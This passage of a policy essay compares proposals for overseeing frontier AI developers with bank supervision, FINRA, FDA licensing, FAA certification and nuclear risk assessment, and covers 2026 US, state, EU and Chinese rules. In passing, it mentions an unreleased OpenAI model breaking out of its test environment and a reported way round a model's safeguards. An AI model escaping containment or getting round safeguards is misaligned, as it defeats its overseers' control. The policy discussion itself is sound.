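This counts against approval at the moment of sale, but not against the mature regulators as a class, because they start regulating before sale. Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries handle products still in development, including experimental aircraft, research on new reactors, new drugs and dangerous germs. They repeatedly found three kinds of rule: risk evaluations, disclosure of safety information, and limits on who may use the product. The FDA's control begins with the first human trial, years before a drug goes on sale. Legislators could write similar rules for AI, and may have partly done so unintentionally. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts, and in most of them "deploy" could be read as covering use inside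 the company.

A drug trial, though, has a starting date and a protocol that sets who gets which dose. A developer can try out a half-trained model on the company's own programming work and give it more freedom the next week, so it would be hard to pick the date from which permission should be required. Officials who follow the company all year don't have to set such a date.

### How bank supervision works

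Peter Wills argued for this kind of oversight in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). By "supervision" he mainly means that officials have broad rights to information about the firm and discretion over what to ask for and how to respond to the answers.

A large bank sends its supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading them takes up most of the supervisors' time. The supervisors also meet people at every level of the bank, from board members to business specialists, and ask questions such as why someone was comfortable with a decision. They investigate further when a report looks odd or a subject is important enough. They can demand internal documents, question employees and check the bank's data themselves. Finance firms have to keep staff from discussing business on private phones and email accounts, so that officials can read the messages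 later. Every year the supervisors review their own work and plan what to examine next.

The supervisors mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well, and leave the bank responsible for those risks. If they find a weakness, they usually tell the bank in a confidential letter and give it time to fix it. A bank that does nothing may get a worse rating, then limits on its growth, then a public order or a fine.

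An AI supervisor working in this way would first examine how a developer decides that a model is safe enough to use, and might rerun a safety test with a surprising result. It could ask for the written reasoning that models produce as they work, logs with customers' names removed, and versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. To act on what it found, it would need some power like the one Wills proposes, to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's deployment.

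This approach suits AI partly because a company can prepare more easily for a test it knows about than for a question an official thinks of that day. The supervisor also oversees the company rather than a single product, so its job includes unreleased models and changes made after release. Continuous oversight is expensive, so it is practical only where accidents would do great harm and there are few firms. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, but it will stop meeting the second if cheap copies of frontier models spread to hundreds of companies.

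Officials don't need to be based at the company. One American bank regulator stations examiners permanently in banks' offices, but British supervisors generally work elsewhere because they can see nearly everything a bank does remotely. Most AI work would also be visible remotely. The main exception is direct study of a model's weights, which officials should probably do on the company's premises, because keeping a second copy in a government building would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

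Much of this is also true of the NRC, whose resident inspectors work at one site all year with wide access. Finance and nuclear power are perhaps the only two American industries with oversight this close, so someone designing an AI agency doesn't really have to choose between them. Bank supervision adds a way of examining companies whose important work happens on computers.

### What banks have that AI lacks

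Bank supervisors can rely on measures that most people in the field accept. Banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day, and regulators set a minimum for *capital*, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. If an examiner is worried but can't say exactly what will go wrong, the bank can hold more capital, which helps against nearly any kind of loss. When a bank fails, the government can close it on a Friday and reopen it under new management on Monday, without insured depositors losing money.

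Frontier AI has no quantity that works like capital. Secure storage and a tested way to shut a model down protect against several kinds of failure, but nobody knows how much of either is enough. Supervisors can often resolve a failed bank over a weekend, but they can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Governments can usually repair even terrible economic damage from bank failures with money, but money couldn't repair the worst harms that people fear from AI. Nuclear power remains the better comparison for the size and reversibility of the hazard.

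Supervisors also often struggle to act on what they know. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in September 2008 after years of reckless mortgage lending. A Senate investigation found that its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008 but did very little to make it change. The bank's fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, and the agency's director called the bank his "largest constituent". Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

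Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget should worry anyone who wants AI developers to pay for their own oversight. If six developers split the cost equally, each would supply about 17 per cent of the AI supervisor's budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. The NRC also gets most of its money from fees, but it collects them from many more plants.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Its assets had roughly tripled in two years, which moved it into a stricter category of supervision while officials were still learning about it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and were too slow to make it fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Customers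 withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next. A frontier developer can also outgrow its supervisory category quickly, and its supervisors may have just as little time to act once they notice a danger.

Wills lists remedies that bank and nuclear regulators already use against capture. Supervisors switch to overseeing a different firm at least every five years, and must wait several years before working for one they supervised. Several agencies can share the job, so that capturing one isn't enough. Officials can also examine one subject at every firm at the same time, which reveals unusually lax firms and risks that run between firms. Sharing the job and examining every firm at once both require more staff, and with only six developers, the waiting period could deter good people from becoming supervisors.

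Supervision may still have done good, because any banks that supervisors steered away from failure don't appear in the record. Rules and scheduled inspections would not obviously have done better at Washington Mutual, where the supervisor had the facts. But the failures suggest writing some responses down in advance. If a developer's model breaks out of a test environment, for example, the law could require a pause until the supervisor agrees to lift it, so that the pause wouldn't depend on someone having the courage to order it.

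### A FINRA for AI

The American politicians and executives who proposed a financial model for AI in 2026 mostly had a different institution in mind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit body that oversees stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Lawyers call a body like FINRA a self-regulatory organisation. Congress has set up similar arrangements for the reliability of the power grid and for horse racing.

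Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for such a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. A model would count as frontier if it scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks. Developers would at first volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in June's executive order. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) led with.

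In the podcast discussion *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed something like the FAA, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had preferred an international body closer to nuclear governance. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all head leading developers and have much the same knowledge of the technology, yet they chose three different reference classes. Kat Duffy, one of the speakers, finds it unsurprising that the Trump administration leaned towards the one friendliest to industry. Kahn reports that Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation.

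Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the administration's own proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Developers had complained about the export controls on Anthropic's models and the changes officials had demanded to OpenAI's, and a standing body seemed likely to be more predictable. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

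The plan then seems to have faltered. It was still reportedly under consideration on 3 September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) called it possibly "our best shot". In the Treasury's version by mid-September, the proposed body would have reported to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That week the president posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A few days later, Bessent told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" for the companies and that they should take responsibility for themselves.

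For now, the accord of 29 September has taken the place of a regulator. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In December the six companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Oddly, the auditors are also due before the standards they are supposed to check. The administration had not announced a FINRA-style body by early December.

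Company-paid auditors are not much like FINRA or the Federal Reserve, because the developer chooses them and they have no power to stop anything. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks auditors could work if somebody independent wrote the standards, as happened in accounting, though that took 28 years. The international accounting board began in 1973 as a group of the profession's own bodies. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it cut its members' ties to the firms they came from, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis prefers this arrangement to an agency because the president can now dismiss the head of nearly any federal agency.

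### Objections to the FINRA model, and replies

Critics can point to weak enforcement at FINRA. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as restricted but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, had found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, would give self-regulators a role in AI oversight but never sole responsibility for it.

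Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that a FINRA-like body could be reasonable. They name five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Their closest parallel on independence is the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. Thomas would respond by designing the board carefully. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and he would keep public governors ahead by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to withhold the money. But Google, Microsoft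 and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power and also develop AI, so the levy helps less than it seems to. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar all industry funding for writing the safety standards.

Neither answer quite deals with the number of members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one and carry on much as before. A body with six members might remove a sixth of the industry by expelling one. Rivalry could help, because each developer would like to see the others inspected, as Thomas says. But all six would benefit from tests that are easy to pass.

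Some AI test results would be national security secrets, unlike the results of any FINRA examination. Thomas concedes that the SEC lacks the necessary security clearances and technical knowledge, so he would build the supervising agency out of CAISI instead and leave most of the examining to a private body.

European and Asian governments may not accept the verdict of a body that American companies pay for as legitimate. Kahn offers a more hopeful precedent, which is that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions. The FDA, however, is a public agency with decades of experience. Thomas favours an idea from Google's white paper, in which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Americans would trust a body that measured the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons but ignored their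 worries about jobs and privacy. A narrow agency can survive that complaint, as the NRC has, if another body handles those other concerns.

The FINRA model has most to offer on access and talent. Outside testers now get access to a model only when the developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Thomas would have Congress make membership compulsory and extend the tests to models that a company uses only internally. He also thinks a private body could pay engineers what they are worth, which Congress has never let a federal agency do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's magazine that he understood the case for starting with voluntary membership but wanted a clear timetable for ending that stage. Without one, a developer could leave as soon as a test went badly.

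Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at CAISI's parent institute, says in the podcast that an AI regulator has to develop its measurement tools while already using them. Once a test decides which models may go on sale, developers will train their models to pass it. They can also run a published test privately and submit a model only once it passes. Hassabis proposes replacing tests that are no longer useful, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writing new ones that developers never see. This should make cheating harder, but a secret test can still measure the wrong thing.

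Tabassi contrasts this with the FDA, which she says could rely on randomised trials when it began. But researchers ran the first well-known randomised drug trial four decades after the 1906 drug law, and good trials became routine only after the 1962 amendments. The FDA therefore took more than half a century to develop much of its method for evaluating drugs, while already regulating them.

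## Does the absence of licensing spoil the comparison?

The FDA could develop its methods while regulating because, from 1938, drug companies had to submit evidence to it before selling a new drug. CAISI receives no applications, since no American company needs a federal licence to train or release an AI model. Some people therefore think it is unfair to compare CAISI's staff with the FDA's or the NRC's. Others reply that the missing licence is part of the problem, and that the comparison is useful because it shows this.

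### How licensing builds an agency

An agency that issues licences can't choose how much work it has, because officials have to read and answer every application, even if they think the danger is small. This is why the boom in reactor orders overwhelmed the AEC in the late 1960s, and why the EPA's workload rose about fivefold when Congress required a finding on every new chemical.

Applications also bring in money. The NRC bills companies by the hour for reviewing their plans and charges each operating reactor about $5 million a year. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical data. CAISI has no such income, so it has to compete for public money to fund every extra post.

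*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why the power to refuse approval also leads companies to produce more evidence. The agency usually wants stronger proof than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests, and runs them the way the agency prefers. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so a company's future profits depend on a long series of decisions by the same officials. It has good reason to earn their trust, which may get its next drug approved sooner.

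Under licensing, companies bear most of the cost, since the experiments cost far more than the agency's decision. That complicates any comparison of staff numbers. An FDA reviewer reads the results of trials that a company paid for and hospitals carried out, while CAISI's staff have to run many tests themselves, with whatever access a developer grants. So licensing makes an agency larger, but it also lets each employee achieve more. For example, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market largely by asking for better data.

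The FDA's staffing shows that a regulator's legal duties affect how many people it needs, separately from the hazard it oversees. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell dietary supplements without first proving them safe or effective. The agency employs thousands of people to regulate drugs and has only a small office for supplements. Drugs are more dangerous on the whole, which explains some of the difference. But if Congress required approval for supplements, the agency would need many more reviewers, even though the supplements would be no more dangerous than before.

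### An excuse, or part of the shortfall?

CAISI could be too small for its present job, or that job could be too limited for the hazard. The NRC is a poor benchmark for whether CAISI can do its present job, because CAISI tests models by agreement and issues no licences. UK AISI is a much better benchmark because it does similar work. But people who make the benchmark argument mostly mean that CAISI's job is too limited, and they can't investigate that by comparing CAISI only with offices whose jobs are equally limited.

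If a serious hazard leads legislators to require licences, and licences lead to large agencies, then comparing AI only with other unlicensed products removes much of the response to hazard that the comparison is meant to measure. By that standard, a country that abolished drug licensing and dismissed its reviewers would have no shortfall. Statisticians know a similar mistake. If a study of whether smoking shortens lives compares only smokers and non-smokers whose lungs are equally healthy, smoking will look much safer than it is, because damaging the lungs is one of the ways it kills.

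This reply assumes that licensing would be a sensible response to AI's hazards. If officials could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, licence reviewers would have nothing useful to do, and a government without them would not be neglecting anything. So the dispute depends largely on whether licensing would work for frontier AI.

Licensing frontier AI wouldn't necessarily require an agency the size of the NRC. As a rough illustration, if six developers each submitted four models a year, and each review occupied 20 officials for three months, the 24 reviews would keep 120 people busy year-round, less than 4 per cent of the NRC's staff of 3,100. With 100 officials per review, the figure would be 600. These aren't estimates of the agency's total size, since it would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to monitor models after release. But they suggest that the NRC needs much of its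 staff because of the number of plants it oversees and the detail of its rules. Licensing AI wouldn't automatically bring a similar number of sites or equally detailed rules.

### What approval regulation relies on

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA, and he and Ezell set out what has to be true for approval regulation to work. From the FDA's experience they draw six conditions that support it:

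| Condition | Why drugs largely meet it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, and the molecule stays the same from trial to sale |
| An identifiable company | One company sponsors the application, and it needs patents to profit |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug before human trials, and outside scientists and hospitals take part |
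| Visible development | An unapproved drug is hard to sell, partly because insurers won't pay for it |
| A manageable industry | Only so many companies work on any one disease, and doctors control prescriptions |

Frontier AI models are hard to license because they can change after approval. A developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to software that lets it do more, and someone would have to decide when those changes required a new approval. Evidence is also harder to combine than it is for drugs. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who take the same compound, but a test of one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

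Two years later, legislators still disagree about which models to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. California and the European Union both set a threshold for the computation used in training, but the European one is a tenth of California's. The federal government instead uses a secret test of hacking ability.

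Models can also be dangerous before anyone sells them. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a thief can steal an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centres where they train and store their models.

Identifying the companies is a smaller problem, because the leading developers are well known. Officials still know much less about them than about banks or drug companies, partly because nobody has regulated them. Regulated companies set up departments to deal with the regulator, and these departments produce much of the information that officials rely on. In addition, a business that adapts somebody else's model may make decisions that affect the model's safety without knowing how the developer built it.

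Visible testing is imperfect even for drugs. When the FDA approved a set of new drugs in 2008, their makers committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. This fits their account of incentives, since a company that already has approval has much less to gain from finishing a study. An AI agency that approved models quickly and asked for the missing evidence later could expect the same from developers.

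It is less certain whether officials could detect a model that a developer trained in secret. The largest training runs use so much computing power that the data centre's owner could probably notice and report them. The cost of these runs also tends to keep the number of developers small, which would help with the last condition. But cheaper training methods could bring in many small developers, and a national agency can't do much about a laboratory in a country with weaker rules.

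Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, though they avoid calling licensing impossible. The two obstacles they single out are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and, probably more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

### Learning to license

They reply to their own objections that regulators learn by experiment. The federal government began regulating ordinary drugs in 1906 without the power to veto them, and the modern system took most of a century to develop. Experience also changed what the FDA accepted as evidence. In some fields it now approves most new drugs based on substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, rather than waiting to see how long patients live. Researchers still argue about whether this is wise.

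Lighter rules can also become stricter. European drug regulators used to ask for less evidence than the FDA did. Europe then moved towards the American system, though one might have expected companies to press the United States to relax its rules. Many observers now think Europe's drug regulation is the stricter of the two. Carpenter and Ezell hope governments will similarly learn from AI reporting rules how to define models, test them and check up on developers, but they add that nothing guarantees such progress.

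The historical argument is stronger than it may look, because regulation created several of the six conditions. Officials can see drug trials because the law requires companies to register the drugs, and a new drug is an identifiable product partly because lawyers wrote a definition. So it would be unreasonable to demand that AI meet these conditions before anyone regulates it. Measurable risk is different, because it also required pharmacologists and statisticians to discover how to run trials well, which Congress couldn't bring about by ordering drug companies to run them.

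Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly is dangerous, because the worst harms from AI might happen before governments have learned enough, and be hard to recover from. Their argument also offers less support for a small CAISI than their conclusion about licensing suggests. A government that postpones licensing until it has better tests can wait to hire reviewers, but it still has to employ people to develop the tests, collect reports of failures and work out what they mean.

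### A proposal modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) starts from many of the same facts but gives a more hopeful assessment of licensing. It proposes adapting the FAA's process for approving new types of aircraft and applying it to any model whose planned training exceeds a high computation threshold.

The developer would first ask for permission to train a model. Its application would describe the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expected at each stage, and its security measures. During training, officials would monitor the model's progress and list the requirements for releasing it, while the developer planned an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and officials would check the results. If the model passed, officials would issue a document saying how the developer could deploy it and what safety measures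 the developer had to maintain afterwards.

Some of this answers Carpenter and Ezell directly. Because each model gets a new list, officials don't have to write one set of rules for every model anybody might build. Permission to train covers the period when a thief could steal the model or the company could start using it internally. Officials would already have been supervising the unreleased OpenAI model when it broke out of its test environment in 2026, though they might not have stopped it.

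*Certified Safe* also argues that the industry suits approval better than one might think. Developers build models in much the same sequence of steps, so officials would know when to intervene, and few companies can afford to train the models that matter. The computation threshold is a weak point, however, because it would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed much larger ones at programming. The paper lists the threshold's crudeness among the proposal's five main challenges, but mostly discusses the risk of covering safe models.

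Carpenter and Ezell worry most about two of the other challenges: writing a complete list of requirements for a safe release, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. (The remaining two are secret deployment, for instance inside the company, and the burden on American innovation.) Their most urgent recommendations are therefore better tests, early work on release requirements, and ways to track large-scale computing.

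The FAA may be a less helpful precedent than it seems. Its engineers can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft when they write requirements for a new one, and even so the FAA relied heavily on Boeing. Officials writing requirements for an AI model with new abilities would depend much more on the developer's advice.

### The order of June 2026

The American government has moved closer to licensing than its official position suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how administration officials who had dismissed AI security risks for months began to take them seriously, and even considered mandatory licensing similar to the FDA's.

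President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up secret tests of models' hacking ability and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer can then offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", who can use it to protect critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

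On paper, the executive order's scheme is nothing like a licence, because developers don't have to take part and still decide when to release their models (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*). The order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports. But it did create tests, a threshold and a review period, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls "significant institutional architecture". A later president or Congress could build on these to make participation compulsory.

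### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration stopped a release by other means. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreigners living in the country as well as customers abroad. To comply, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality. It decided it couldn't and shut the models down.

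According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, another private organisation had reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it the model was safe. By Cato's account, the government acted on spoken evidence and produced no expert report. After weeks of private negotiation it lifted the controls, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards that send more requests to weaker models. OpenAI meanwhile delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

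Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in one respect than open licensing. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval, but concedes that an agency acting under a law passed by Congress has to give technical reasons, publish them and allow appeals. Bullock, who favours more AI regulation than Cato does, also describes the June decision as a "de facto licensing regime". He thinks the ban may have been justified, but objects to the government having to improvise it with powers that weren't designed for AI.

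By its own account, Anthropic had cooperated with official testing, and the government restricted its model anyway. The episode shows that cooperation gave Anthropic no reliable protection, but Cato goes too far when it infers from it that companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to the voluntary tests.

None of this was approval regulation, because nobody had connected the tests to the veto. The June order created tests but no power to refuse a model, and the export controls, which amounted to a refusal, weren't tied to any published test. A drug company knows roughly which trials the FDA will want, so the threat of refusal leads it to run them. Anthropic couldn't have known which experiment would have kept Fable online. This kind of veto can stop a dangerous model, but it gives developers little reason to gather better evidence about the next one.

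The ban also weakens the excuse that CAISI can be small because nobody in government has to decide whether a model may go on sale. In June, officials decided whether the public could use one of the world's most capable models, and CAISI, the government's own testing office, was only peripherally involved. That decision makes the comparison with the NRC fairer.

The White House accord of September doesn't change the position much, since it contains no requirement to get permission before a release.

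### State, European and Chinese rules

Binding rules do exist elsewhere. METR (2026) summarises the European and state laws, and the table below lists them alongside the federal order and China's rules.

| Rules | Which models or developers | Main duties | Can officials refuse before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Models above a secret hacking threshold | None; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | No |
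| California, since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500m | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | As California | As California, with a fuller framework and 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | As California | As California, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly filing and fee; the safety framework and yearly outside audits are required only from January 2028 | No, but the developer must file first |
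| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Generally, training above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China, since August 2023 | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes |

California passed its law in September 2025 and New York followed in December, then amended its version in March 2026 to match California's more closely, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. All three state laws let a developer write its own safety framework and then require the developer to follow it. In California, a developer that violates its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules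 can.

Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027 a large developer may not operate a frontier model there unless it has a disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every year. But the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

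The Illinois audits have limits too. They check whether a company followed its own procedures, and the company hires the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and doubts that Illinois has the capacity to prevent this. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

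These laws are a fair test of the learning that Carpenter and Ezell recommend. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way out of the dilemma between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. So the state trusts developers to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This gives California regular information about work that a test at release would miss.

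However, a disclosure law does less than a licence to make a reluctant company produce evidence. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies in California by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, while its competitors publish much more. The state has no realistic way to demand a better one, whereas a licensing agency could send back an application like that.

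European law goes further. The EU's code of practice spells out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Before a signatory sells a high-risk model in Europe, it must send the AI Office a report on what the model can do and why the remaining risks are acceptable. The code also recommends that evaluators get at least 20 working days with a model before release. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

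The EU's reporting system for AI is quite close to the American drug law of 1938, except that developers don't have to wait to see whether officials object. If the EU added a waiting period and a right to object, it would have a basic form of approval regulation, and the AI Office would probably need more staff to read the reports in time.

China already requires something like a licence. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should answer at least 90 per cent of a large sample of them acceptably. More than 300 services had registered by the end of that year. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops but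 doesn't offer to the public.

China's hundreds of registrations show that a government can make AI companies wait for permission, but not that it can license models for catastrophic risk. Chinese officials could avoid the measurement problem because much of what they wanted to prevent was forbidden content, which a tester can recognise in a model's answers. A model that passes such a test could still be very good at breaking into a power company's computers.

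### What Congress is considering

American proposals have moved away from licensing since Sam Altman called for it before the Senate in 2023. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint instead proposes writing recent state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Khanna's plan to license both training and deployment is an exception.

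The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its rules for frontier models closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it would override state laws on AI development for three years. A separate bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Neither had become law by early December.

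Bullock likes most of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, though he opposes it as written because it overrides too many state laws. He wants federal rules soon mainly because expertise takes years to build. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within the next decade, or even two years, the federal government will have to regulate it, and the government can't assemble a competent staff in a few months. This is an argument for hiring people before there are licences to issue. The AEC and the EPA both got new work faster than they could find people to do it, and the delay hurt the companies waiting for decisions.

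The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly seven to ten times its present budget, and take it out of the standards institute. CAISI would license auditors instead of models. It would set their minimum standards, make rules about conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of auditors who fell short. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which goes beyond what Illinois will require. But Bullock points out that the draft leaves it unclear whether a developer would have to change anything if an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

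## Are AI's harms too uncertain for these regulators' methods?

An auditor who judges whether a developer's precautions are adequate has to know what harm they should prevent, how likely that harm is, and how much the precautions reduce the risk. Reactor inspectors and drug reviewers can usually answer these questions at least roughly. Carpenter and Ezell treat measurable risk as a condition for approval regulation, and many people think AI doesn't meet it. If they are right, the comparison with the NRC and FDA is weaker, because much of the work of those agencies' staff depends on measuring risk.

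### How the NRC estimates the chance of a meltdown

*Probabilistic risk assessment* breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start it, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each happens. Then they draw an *event tree*. The NRC's *Event tree* page defines this as a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails, until every branch ends in recovery or core damage. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives that branch's frequency.

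The NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, from 2005, gives numbers for a short event tree. Nuclear fuel gives off heat even after a reactor shuts down, so the plant still needs power for cooling. If the grid connection fails, emergency generators should start. If they don't, the plant must rely on batteries and on pumps that run on steam or diesel until someone restores power.

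| What happens after the grid connection fails | Calculation | Roughly how often, per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.0359 × 0.99849 | Once in 28 years |
| Emergency power fails, but the plant copes | 0.0359 × 0.00151 × 0.9448 | Once in 20,000 years |
| Emergency power fails and the plant can't cope | 0.0359 × 0.00151 × 0.0552 | Once in 330,000 years |

The bottom row is the one that damages the core. Across the 103 American reactors then running, it implies one such accident in about 3,200 years. (Earthquakes, floods and fires need separate studies.)

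The analysts could produce the 330,000-year figure without watching a reactor for that long because each step has its own record. Plants report every loss of grid power, and staff test the generators regularly. To work out how often the whole emergency supply fails, analysts use a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Faults with a shared cause matter most. Suppose that each of two generators fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one careless maintenance crew disables both once in 1,000 attempts, the second generator helps far less than it would if the failures were independent.

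### What a clinical trial can rule out

A drug trial counts harms directly. In *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment* (Levin and Soukup, 2024), two FDA statisticians advise companies to name the harms of special interest before the trial, such as those a similar drug has caused. In their example, 500 patients take a new drug for a year and 500 take a comparison treatment. Six patients on the new drug and two in the other group have strokes.

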